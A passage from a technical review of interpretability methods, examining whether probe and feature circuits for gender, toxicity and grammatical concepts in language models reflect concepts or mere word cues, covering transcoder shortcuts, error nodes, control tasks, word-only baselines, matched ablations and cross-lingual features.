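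The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another. This matters a good deal for a last-token probe, because a slur in the middle of a sentence can affect it only through attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the omission hides the concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from options labelled A, B and C, and answered "B". The original graph contained a direct link from the token "B" in the prompt to the output "B", as if the model had only copied a letter. It didn't show why the model attended to that letter and not to "A" or "C".

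Their remedy splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before normalisation, the score with which position q attends to position k is

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where W is a fixed matrix for each attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer). If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, one feature from each position. For the multiple-choice question, this revealed features for "correct answer" at the position of the right option. Kamath and colleagues confirmed their role by strengthening and weakening them, which changed the model's answer.

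A toxicity circuit could mislead in the same way. Suppose the model attends to an offensive word from the last position only if it has recognised the sentence as an attack on someone. The graph would show a strong link from the slur detector to the probe, but it would omit the recognition of the attack, which is part of the frozen attention pattern. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) list frozen attention as a limitation of *CLT-Forge*, a software library that the probe study used for part of its pipeline, and plan to address it. Kamath and colleagues write that the missing information makes the graphs useless for many prompts. However, their own method uses SAEs on the residual stream, so the links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

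### Cross-layer shortcuts

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed by ICML, demonstrates this in a model small enough to set every weight by hand. The longer version on LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, gives the details.

The toy model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons:

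e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The second layer combines the comparisons:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both comparisons succeed. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, recognising particular inputs and writing the final answer directly to the second layer. But the real model no longer gives the correct answer when the connection between its layers is disabled. An ordinary transcoder with separate features for each layer recovered the two steps.

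Training favours the shortcut because it penalises active features. Once an early feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. Some versions of the penalty also include the length of what a feature writes, but they concatenate all its writes into one vector before measuring the length. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of 16 layers, the combined length is √16 = 4, compared with a total of 16 for 16 separate features.

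There is some evidence of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while similarly trained layer-by-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all contributions to the most likely next token came from layers 0 and 1 with an open cross-layer transcoder by Hanna and Piotrowski, but built up steadily across the network with layer-by-layer transcoders. Palit and colleagues took their transcoders from Hanna and Piotrowski's tracing library, so the toxicity circuit in Gemma may well depend on that same cross-layer transcoder.

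*cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* also compares the two kinds of transcoder on the MIT software licence, where Gemma correctly predicts "sell" after a list of verbs. The layer-by-layer circuit included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the predictions toward forms like "publishing" and "printing", so they evidently affect the original model's predictions. The cross-layer circuit had no such features and mostly linked the output to early features for individual tokens. A researcher with only the cross-layer circuit would have concluded that the model had merely memorised the text.

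The equivalent for toxicity would be a model that detects a slur, determines that it is aimed at the reader, and then writes to the probe's direction. In ordinary text the slur alone often predicts the outcome, so the transcoder's slur feature could write directly to the later layer. Ablating that feature would then also remove the part of the score that the model actually computes through the intermediate step, making the feature look more important than it is, much as ablation at the embedding does.

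The LessWrong post acknowledges that the evidence is limited. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence text, so the layer-by-layer transcoders could have invented the general features. Lookup tables may also be much harder to learn for real language than for 16 inputs. One commenter tried the post's preferred remedy, a separate penalty for each layer, on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were distributed. Palit and colleagues found features at layers 6, 7, 9 and 11, so their transcoders do not collapse everything into the first two layers.

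Transcoders that work layer by layer can also learn features that don't match the model's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When a single input made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a separate feature for it, although the network treats it like any other input. Olah presents this as an informal note with low confidence. In language models, a feature for a frequent phrase might similarly reflect the transcoder's training data and not anything in the model.

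Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined how GPT-2 completes a span of years, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with a later year. Earlier work had explained this behaviour by other means. The cross-layer circuit supported the method overall but differed in some ways from the known mechanism. Repeating the toxicity analysis with layer-by-layer transcoders would be a useful check. If later features for insults or threats appeared between the slurs and the probe, the shortcut would be the likelier explanation for their absence from the original circuit.

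### What the features leave out

A transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly. Attribution graphs represent the missing part with error nodes, which carry influence but have no interpretation. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report that their transcoders explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Their replacement score is about 0.8, so around a fifth of the input words' influence on the output passes through at least one error node.

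These figures are for next-token logits. Palit and colleagues don't report the corresponding share for their probe scores. It could be larger or smaller, since the error may align more or less with the probe's direction than with the logit's. If 30% of a toxicity score came through error nodes, a circuit of slur detectors would describe at most the other 70%.

The part a transcoder misses may not be a fair sample of what the model computes. Training favors features that often reduce the error, and a feature for a frequent word has many chances to do so. A feature for something rarer, such as contempt in polite language, contributes less and is more likely to end up in the error. This is a plausible guess that nobody seems to have tested on probe circuits. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders (related dictionaries trained jointly on several layers), offers some indirect support. It found that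 most crosscoder features depended on only one or two layers and tended to respond to surface patterns such as digits, while the features that worked consistently across layers matched concepts like US states.

A researcher could measure the problem by applying the toxicity probe to the error alone. If the error separates toxic sentences from their polite rewrites almost as well as the features do, the circuit is missing information that the probe could use. Running the same comparison on sentences that contain the same offensive words but differ in intent would show whether the missing information concerns toxicity itself.

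## Control probes, word-only baselines and matched feature sets

Even if Palit and colleagues had also ablated random features, they wouldn't have known whether the features in their toxicity circuit respond to swear words or to toxicity, because ablating either kind should have a larger effect than ablating random features. Each control rules out one alternative explanation, and researchers designed most of the standard ones for alternatives other than word influence. A study can therefore pass several of them and still mistake a feature that detects words for one that represents a concept.

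### Arbitrary labels for every word

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its training data even if the model encodes nothing of the property in question. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks. They applied them to part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. If "walk" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The result is a difference between two accuracies:

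selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe reaches 97% accuracy on real tags and 92% on random ones. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so much of its accuracy may come from mapping words to tags without using their role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns "walk" is usually a verb.

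Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. When they compared layers of ELMo, an early language model, the second layer gave about the same tagging accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

Two later papers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve a control task without any training. It returns the label a word had in the training data and guesses the most frequent label for new words, so that

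accuracy = 1 − (share of new words in the test data) × (error rate of always guessing the most frequent label)

With 5% new words and an error rate of 80%, this comes to 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. The other criticism concerns the assumption that only the probe learns the random labels, regardless of the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by switching to a model with random weights. Control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it compared, which shows that the activations also affect control accuracy.

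This second finding makes control tasks more useful for studying word influence. High control accuracy at a layer means that word identity is still easy to read there, which is a reason to suspect any probe trained on that layer.

High selectivity is less informative. Arbitrary labels for thousands of words are hard for a linear probe to learn, but a gender probe can rely on "she", "her" and a few other words, so it could just count pronouns and still be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong when a few words are enough to predict the property.

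A probe that labels whole biographies needs a different control task because its labels apply to whole texts rather than individual words. One option would be to train a second probe to detect an arbitrary word, such as "also", in biographies where it occurs about as often as "she". If this probe were as accurate as the gender probe, the presence of a word would be enough to explain the gender probe's accuracy.

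### Why shuffled labels leave the words in place

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the training texts and retrain the probe. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. A flaw in the evaluation, such as near-duplicates across the training and test data, can then make the probe look successful on new texts. If the probe trained on shuffled labels performs at chance on new texts, such flaws are less likely.

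Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used this control for probes of five factors that affect how people assign blame, including whether someone acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. They probed five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was above chance at most middle and later layers, and it approached 90% for intention and duty in the three larger models. The shuffled-label probes stayed near 50%, which is chance, in all five models.

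This result doesn't count against the token explanation. If 50 women's biographies contain "she" and 50 men's biographies don't, shuffling the labels leaves about 25 texts in each group labelled "woman", so neither the pronoun nor the subject's gender predicts the label any more. A probe that counts pronouns and one that represents gender would both fall to chance. To tell them apart, a control would have to break the label's link with the concept while keeping its link with the words, or the reverse. Reassigning labels can't do this when the words and the concept coincide in every text, so the control needs texts where they don't, like those of the crossed design.

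Yu and colleagues also used shuffled-label probes as a control for interventions. They pushed activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the blame the model assigned rose or fell as theories of human judgement predict. To pass, a direction had to have a more reliable effect than both a random direction and one from a shuffled-label probe. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, task and factor passed, so the directions do affect the model's judgements. A direction for words like "deliberately" might well pass too, since such words ought to affect how much blame a model assigns.

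### Classifiers that receive only words

A word-only classifier tests the token explanation more directly. It uses the text's words without the language model's activations. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Some versions count short sequences of characters instead, which can catch misspelled slurs or the shared ending of "actress" and "waitress". If such a classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the words.

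Yu and colleagues found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better than a word-only TF-IDF baseline at most layers. They did not claim this for the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, although the shuffled-label controls for those models were fine. Comparing probes with the word-only baseline therefore showed a difference between models that the shuffled-label controls did not.

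The comparison is stronger for the stories the researchers constructed, which fall into eight types of scenario. The researchers trained the probes on seven types and tested them on the eighth, so words specific to one type were of little use. They also varied the names and phrasing and left out explicit statements of the five factors.

However, the comparison may favour the probes in two ways. First, the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the probes used activations from just before the answer. If the reasoning contained "she did this deliberately", a probe could pick up the word "deliberately", while a classifier given only the story could not. Second, the constructed stories involve several people. In one, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are inside the building, while the platoon leader and the soldier know. A classifier that receives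 the story but not the question has to give the same answer for all three, so a probe could beat it just by recognising which person the question names. Yu and colleagues describe their control as TF-IDF on the scenario text, so both problems seem likely. A fairer baseline would also include the words of the question and of the model's reasoning.

A weak baseline can make any probe look good. Yu and colleagues tried a keyword-scoring rule on a separate task, predicting how much responsibility human judges assign to someone. The rule was right in 21.5% of cases, compared with 40.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. A researcher who used only this rule would greatly underestimate what the words reveal. A better baseline is a word-only classifier fitted to the same training data as the probe and tested with pairs of words as well as single ones.

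Even a good baseline does not show how the probe works. If the baseline matches the probe, words are enough for the task, as word deletion showed for the biographies, but the probe might still use something else. If the baseline falls short, the probe has access to information that word counts lack, which could be word order or grammar rather than the concept. Comparing scores within a class would give a little more information. If the women's biographies that score highest on the probe also score highest on TF-IDF, the probe probably depends on much the same words.

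### Harmfulness probes that learn trigger words

Probes that detect harmful requests matter in practice because developers could use them as safety filters that need little compute. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but use dangerous-sounding words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of them. Because these prompts contain the word cues without any harmful intent, the result is much stronger evidence of word influence than a comparison of accuracies could be.

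The false positives may have other causes too. The paper reports that the probes also learned patterns in how the training prompts gave instructions, and that their accuracy dropped severely on new datasets in general. The format of some XSTest prompts might have triggered the probes. Measuring the false positive rate on harmless prompts in the same format but without words like "kill" would help show how much the vocabulary contributes. If that rate were 10%, most of the 40–80% would come from the vocabulary, whereas a rate of 40% would mean the vocabulary explains much less.

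The paper also compares probes on the first layer after the embedding, a middle layer and the last layer. All did well on data like their training data, and all failed to a similar extent on other data. A model can compute little beyond the words by the first layer, so we would expect this pattern if the deeper probes also relied on words. It doesn't prove that they do, because probes can have similar error rates for different reasons.

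*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used separate probes for specific kinds of harm, such as employment scams, and listed the ten highest-scoring words in each category. Many were related to the category, but the lists also contained harmless words like "say", "top" and "stopped". The paper suggests that the probes may have learned how words are used in the training data rather than harm itself. The related words don't show that the probes represent harm either, because a probe that represents scams and one that only detects scam vocabulary would both give "scam" a high score.

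This problem was already known from probes trained without labels. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that such probes could pick up random words inserted into the texts instead of the property the researchers were looking for. Labels can direct a probe towards the right property, but not when words in the texts predict the labels as well as the property does.

### Random features in equal number

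The usual control for a circuit is to disturb the same number of randomly chosen features. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) got unusually clear results with this control in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a study of how image models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They trained transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and traced each prediction back to a circuit of features such as "fire" or "red".

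They then added random noise to the circuit's features and measured the change in the negative log-likelihood of the correct label. At the highest noise level, it rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed, so the label's probability fell to between about a quarter and a thirtieth of its original value. The same noise on an equal number of features outside the circuit raised the negative log-likelihood by at most 0.0058, which lowers the label's probability by about 0.6%.

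Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that neither the number of features nor the amount of noise explains the effect, but their random-feature control is much too weak to show what the features represent. Their transcoders have 49,152 features per layer and keep 1,024 of them active, about 2%, so a random feature will usually be inactive. As in the ablations by Palit and colleagues, the researchers selected features for their influence, so a large effect mostly confirms that the selection worked.

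With text, a random set of features will rarely include one for an influential word. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 20 respond to "she", "her" and similar words. A random set of 50 features contains on average 50 × 20/32,768 = 0.03 of them, so about 97% of such sets would contain none. A circuit made only of pronoun detectors would therefore beat the control easily, and by roughly as much as a circuit that represents gender.

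Two other checks in the study concern what the features mean. In one, annotators judged 300 links between a feature's label and the abstract concept the feature contributed to, along with 75 mismatched pairs. Among the links on which a majority agreed, annotators saw a specific relation to the concept in 74.6%, compared with 22.9% of the mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs control for people's tendency to find a connection between almost any two things. In the biography circuit, however, annotators would surely see a specific relation between "she" and gender, whatever the feature does.

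The other check addresses the token problem more directly. Some icons have the name of the concept written on them, so CLIP could identify the concept from the text. Ding and colleagues analysed these icons separately and found that CLIP used a distinct route through features for text. Text recognition software found letters or digits in only 1.0% of the remaining icons, and none of that text revealed the concept. A circuit found on the remaining icons therefore can't depend on a written label, but it may still depend on another conventional cue, such as fire for anger.

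### Features matched for activation and influence

A better comparison set would resemble the circuit in everything except its relation to the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) is one of the studies that move toward this. It ablated probe directions in small sequence models and compared them with random directions along which the activations varied about as much, to within 20%. Ablating the random directions never caused a relative drop of more than 0.004, so the large variation in activations along the probe direction can't be the only reason it matters.

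A study of SHAP shows why features need to be matched for activation. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input contributes in different combinations. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, using film reviews. They tested whether SHAP scores for a single sentence or scores averaged over many sentences better predicted the size of a feature's effect when ablated. For a linear probe, the single-sentence scores seemed far better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the averaged scores. But many of the candidate features were inactive in the sentence being tested. Among active features only, the single-sentence scores lost their advantage (0.20 against 0.29), so most of the original difference had come from comparing active features with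 inactive ones.

A stronger control for a probe circuit could therefore use features that

- belong to the same layers and fire at similar token positions;
- fire about as often and as strongly;
- lower the probe score by about as much when ablated; and
- have no relation to the concept, in the judgement of people who do not know which set a feature comes from.

Because the third condition makes both sets lower the score equally, the drop in score can't distinguish them. The researcher has to compare them on a measure that wasn't used in the matching, such as the gap between women's and men's scores.

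In an invented example, a gender probe is trained on texts about female nurses and male professors, so features for nursing words also raise its score. A researcher ablates five features that seem to represent gender, which lowers the average score for female nurses by 0.20. Ablating five nursing features lowers it by the same amount. The test texts are biographies of female and male nurses. Some are edited to remove pronouns but still contain "mother of two" or "father of two".

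| Ablated features | Loss of score, female nurses | Change in the gap between women and men | The same change, texts without pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five nursing features (matched) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Five "gender" features, if they detect pronouns | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Five "gender" features, if they represent gender | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The nursing features show that the loss of 0.20 has nothing to do with gender as such, although it makes the gender features look special compared with the random ones. The nursing features fire equally for women and men, so ablating them leaves the gap unchanged. Ablating the gender features reduces the gap, which shows that they carry information about gender that equally influential features do not. But ablating the pronoun detectors reduces it just as much on the ordinary texts. Only the texts without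 pronouns distinguish the gender features from the pronoun detectors, so the matched set can complement the crossed design but not replace it.

Suitable features may be hard to find. Nearly all of a toxicity probe's most influential features may concern insults, which leaves few others to match them with. The researcher could match the total influence of the two sets rather than individual features, or accept a tolerance like Jiang's 20%. Matching on measured ablation effects would also be wise, because gradient estimates can be too low for early word features. Raters can also misjudge which features are unrelated to the concept. A feature for "volunteering" may seem unrelated to gender but differ between women's and men's biographies in the dataset.

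### Refitting the probe after ablation

When ablation lowers a probe's score, the information may still be in the activations, in a form this particular probe does not use. Jiang tested for this by training a new probe after the ablation. The models had to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones, and a linear probe read this state from the activations. Jiang removed the probe's direction w, scaled to length one, from each activation vector h:

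h′ = h − (h·w)w

A new probe on h′ recovered the original accuracy in every case. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after in one transformer, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in one Mamba model (an architecture without attention). In a broader check of 60 runs, removing one direction changed the accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two.

Jiang's explanation uses an activation vector that contains the same value twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y), where the old probe fails but a new one works perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. Because y is still present either way, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

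To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all these directions reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Some of these representations had seemed irrelevant when Jiang removed only one direction. Even this procedure could still leave information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

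For the biographies, the corresponding test would be to ablate the circuit and then train a new probe to predict gender. SHIFT's retraining step is similar, but it trains a profession probe. If the new gender probe failed, the circuit would contain all the linearly available gender information. If it succeeded, some gender information would remain outside the circuit. That information could be a representation of the woman or just the names and family words the circuit had missed. Testing the new probe on texts without those words would help distinguish the two.

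One of Jiang's tasks has a token confound. The model reads a sequence of brackets, and the label is the nesting depth at each point. This depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe for "nesting" may only be reading two token counts. Jiang therefore ran a follow-up in which the probe had to identify which brackets were still open, at positions where the counts didn't help. This is a good example for language studies to follow, because the new label can't be derived from the counts.

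### How the reference value can reverse a result

Mean ablation and its variants need a reference value from other texts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how much this choice can matter. Gao and Gao studied models that see a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and must label a new sentence by the same rule. They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. To test whether the attention heads in their circuit were sufficient, they kept those heads and replaced the output of all other heads at the last position.

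Replacing the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with averages from ordinary text made the circuit seem worthless. For labels made of rare words, the measure fell from 1.13 to −0.79 when only the circuit was kept, compared with −0.83 for a random set of heads and −0.82 when no heads were kept. The averages were so unlike the original outputs that the later layers no longer worked properly, whichever heads were kept. When the replacement values came from similar prompts instead, the measure fell by 0.47 with an extended version of the circuit and by 0.98 with a random set of heads.

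Replacement values can distort results even when they come from similar prompts. At first, Gao and Gao took the values from the next prompt in their file. For one set of prompts, the next prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replaced heads still received useful information about the answer. The circuit appeared to do better than the full model by 0.49, but after they switched to prompts with the same pair of labels, it did worse by 0.28. For another set, the next prompt had the two labels exchanged, so the replacement values pointed to the wrong answer. Correcting this reversed a result for one of the other models.

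A biography experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a pronoun feature contributes 0.4 to the score of each woman's biography and nothing to a man's. If the reference value comes from another woman's biography, replacing the feature's activation doesn't change the score, so the feature seems irrelevant. If it comes from a man's biography, the score drops by 0.4. The best reference for a female nurse's biography is probably a similar biography of a male nurse. Using a male professor's biography would change both gender and profession, so either could cause a drop in score.

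### Feature scores and the stability of the selection

All these controls take the set of features as given, but the set depends on how researchers select it. Many researchers rank features by how closely their activation follows the behaviour they want to explain. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but it fits their general results. On new prompts, ablating sets of features selected by gradient-based attribution had larger effects than ablating sets selected by correlation or probe weights. This supports using attribution to find features that cause a score, but not to tell a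 pronoun detector from a gender feature.

Agreement between attribution methods is not much of a safeguard either. For a small neural-network probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between SHAP and two gradient-based methods, but none of the three had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured size of a feature's effect. Part of this discrepancy may be due to the design, since a feature can contribute to the probe's output, which the attribution scores measure, without changing GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, which is the measured effect.

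Their test with edited sentences is more relevant to word influence. They added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. After an addition, attribution scores on the edited sentence identified the features whose activation had changed fairly well, with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. After a deletion, the score was 0.52. A researcher who deletes "she" and looks for the affected features in a new attribution graph may therefore miss them, and should compare activations before and after the deletion instead.

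The selected features can also change during the experiment. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, including some that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the SAE at the next layer kept in 74–89% of cases. The features that entered or dropped out accounted for most of the measured change. An ordinary attribution graph misses this because it assumes the same features stay active. Li's corrected version reduced the typical error in predicting the new activations from 0.739 to 0.121, but it was worse at predicting the model's own output in a test of subject–verb agreement. Many of these changes therefore seem to reflect the SAE's cutoff more than the model's computation.

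In a gender circuit, a feature for "woman" might be missing only because it fell just below the cutoff. If it appeared after a researcher ablated a "she" feature, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had switched from the word to the concept. The standard SAEs that keep every positive activation are less prone to this. In the pair that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

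Li also compared SAEs from different training runs. When each SAE kept only its own selected features, a graph transferred from one run to another lost much of its content, and the lost part again lay just below the cutoff. Repeating a circuit analysis with several SAEs would show which features appear every time. These may well include pronoun detectors, since "she" is frequent enough for almost any SAE to learn a feature for it.

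## Tests that keep the concept and change the words

A pronoun detector may turn up in every SAE, but it shouldn't fire when a text conveys the subject's gender without pronouns. Studies that changed the words, most drastically by switching to another language, found features that kept working. These studies are the best evidence that some feature circuits detect more than particular words. However, none of them examined a probe for a person's gender or for toxicity, and a broader kind of word detector could explain at least part of each result.

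### Grammatical features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to grammatical concepts, such as plural number, past tense and feminine gender, in more than one language. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. The test sentences came from a collection with grammatical annotations for every word, and the languages included Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Russian.

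They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each combination of concept and language. Its input was the residual stream at layer 16, in the middle of the model, summed over all tokens of a sentence. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected the probe's logit (the probe score, not a next-token logit) and kept the 32 most influential features. Since the SAE and the probe use the same layer, the estimates should be nearly exact. But this also means each "circuit" is a single layer of features and doesn't show how the model computed them.

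For two languages, the overlap between the selected sets is

overlap = (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set)

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which would mean that two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. Two random sets of 32 from a dictionary of 32,768 would share 0.03 features on average. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

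Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated the features that were in the top set for at least two languages. For Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Ablating only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered performance to 64%. The researchers also ablated the features specific to one language and concluded that the probes depend mainly on the shared ones.

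The ablations are weaker evidence than the overlap. As in the toxicity circuits, the researchers selected features for the strength of their effect, so a large drop is partly due to the selection. They also selected the features using the probes of every language in the test. A stricter experiment would select features using 14 of the 15 languages with grammatical gender and ablate them in the remaining one.

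If the cue tokens are English words, the other languages fill two cells of the crossed design, one for sentences with the concept but no English cues and one for sentences with neither. The missing cell, with the cues but not the concept, would need sentences like "The news is good", where "news" has the typical plural ending but is singular.

### What could carry over between scripts

A list of English words can't explain why a feature fires on Hebrew or Chinese. English "parents" and Russian "родители" share no letters or tokens, so a detector for one should not respond to the other unless the model has learned that they are related. Changing the script is therefore a much harder test than replacing "she" with "Ms".

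Related languages provide a weaker test. English, French and Spanish all form many plurals with -s, and many feminine words in Spanish and Italian end in -a. If a tokenizer splits off these endings, a detector for one ending could work in several languages. Overlap between Spanish and Italian is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than overlap between Spanish and Hebrew.

Some tokens also appear in languages that use different scripts. Russian and Japanese text often contains loanwords, brand names and abbreviations in Latin letters, and most of the languages write years with the same digits. A sentence that contains "1998" is probably more likely than average to be in the past tense, so a feature that activates on years could help a past-tense probe in nearly every language.

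Sentence length could have a similar effect, because the researchers summed the activations instead of averaging them. If one word in ten is a plural noun, a five-word sentence has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-word sentence has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance. A feature that fires on every token, or on every comma, has a larger sum in longer sentences, so it would help predict plurals in any language. Languages with similar word order could likewise share a feature tied to a position in the sentence, such as the subject at the beginning.

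These explanations probably don't account for most of the overlap. A length feature should help with every concept, but the sets of shared features for different concepts had only 13.9% in common on average. Masculine gender and singular number had more in common, 40.6%, which makes sense because many pronouns and adjectives express both. Repeating the analysis on sentences of equal length without digits or Latin letters would show how much of the overlap remains.

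A multilingual word list seems the hardest explanation to exclude. By layer 16, the model could have looked up each word form separately and marked "cats", "Katzen" and "кошки" as plural without using the rest of the sentence. The feature would be abstract in that it represents what the words have in common, but it would still be a property of single words. Sentences like "He put the book down" could test whether the feature also uses context. "Put" can be present or past, and only "he" shows that it is past here, because the present would be "puts".

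Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation and checked whether, for example, a present-tense sentence came out in the past tense. One feature was often enough to change the intended property, and the intervention rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, one feature was often not enough, and the strength needed tuning for each concept and language. Some features with a large effect on the probe also had no similar effect on the generated text. The translation experiment therefore supports the features they selected by hand more than the full sets of 32.

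These results also do not carry over directly to the biography probe, because grammatical gender is a property of nouns. The French word for "table" is feminine, for example, so a feature for grammatical gender need not represent that a biography is about a woman.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues compared circuits for prompts that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The target was the output token, not a probe score. In each language, the circuit contained features for antonyms, for smallness and for the language of the text. The language features determined which language the answer was in.

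The researchers tested this account by exchanging one part at a time:

| Features removed | Features inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | A different language | The same answer in the new language |

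The first two exchanges are strong evidence that the synonym and heat features are not detectors for English words. They came from English prompts but produced the right kind of answer in Chinese, where the model had to write a different word in a different script. In the synonym exchange, Lindsey and colleagues inserted the features at six times their activation in the English prompt, and the output changed only above about four times that level. They call this strength unnatural, so the exchange shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the features play the same role in each.

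Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential nodes. Comparing the graphs alone would have understated how much the languages share. The same could happen with a gender circuit, where a feature might be active on a biography without pronouns but missing from that biography's graph.

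In the crossed design, the French and Chinese prompts again contain the concept without the English cue words. No prompt contains "small" without asking about size, such as one about a small claims court. The model could also have learned that "small", "petit" and "小" are common translations of each other without learning a wider concept of size. The researchers mention that many features seemed to fire simply on the words "hot" and "small", and that they chose those with the most influence in the graph.

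A broader experiment compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. As a baseline, the researchers used unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages. This doesn't control for names and numbers, since a translation keeps a year such as 1945 and an unrelated paragraph usually doesn't contain it. Paragraphs on the same topic, with the same names and dates but different claims, would be a better control.

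### Syntax in garden-path sentences

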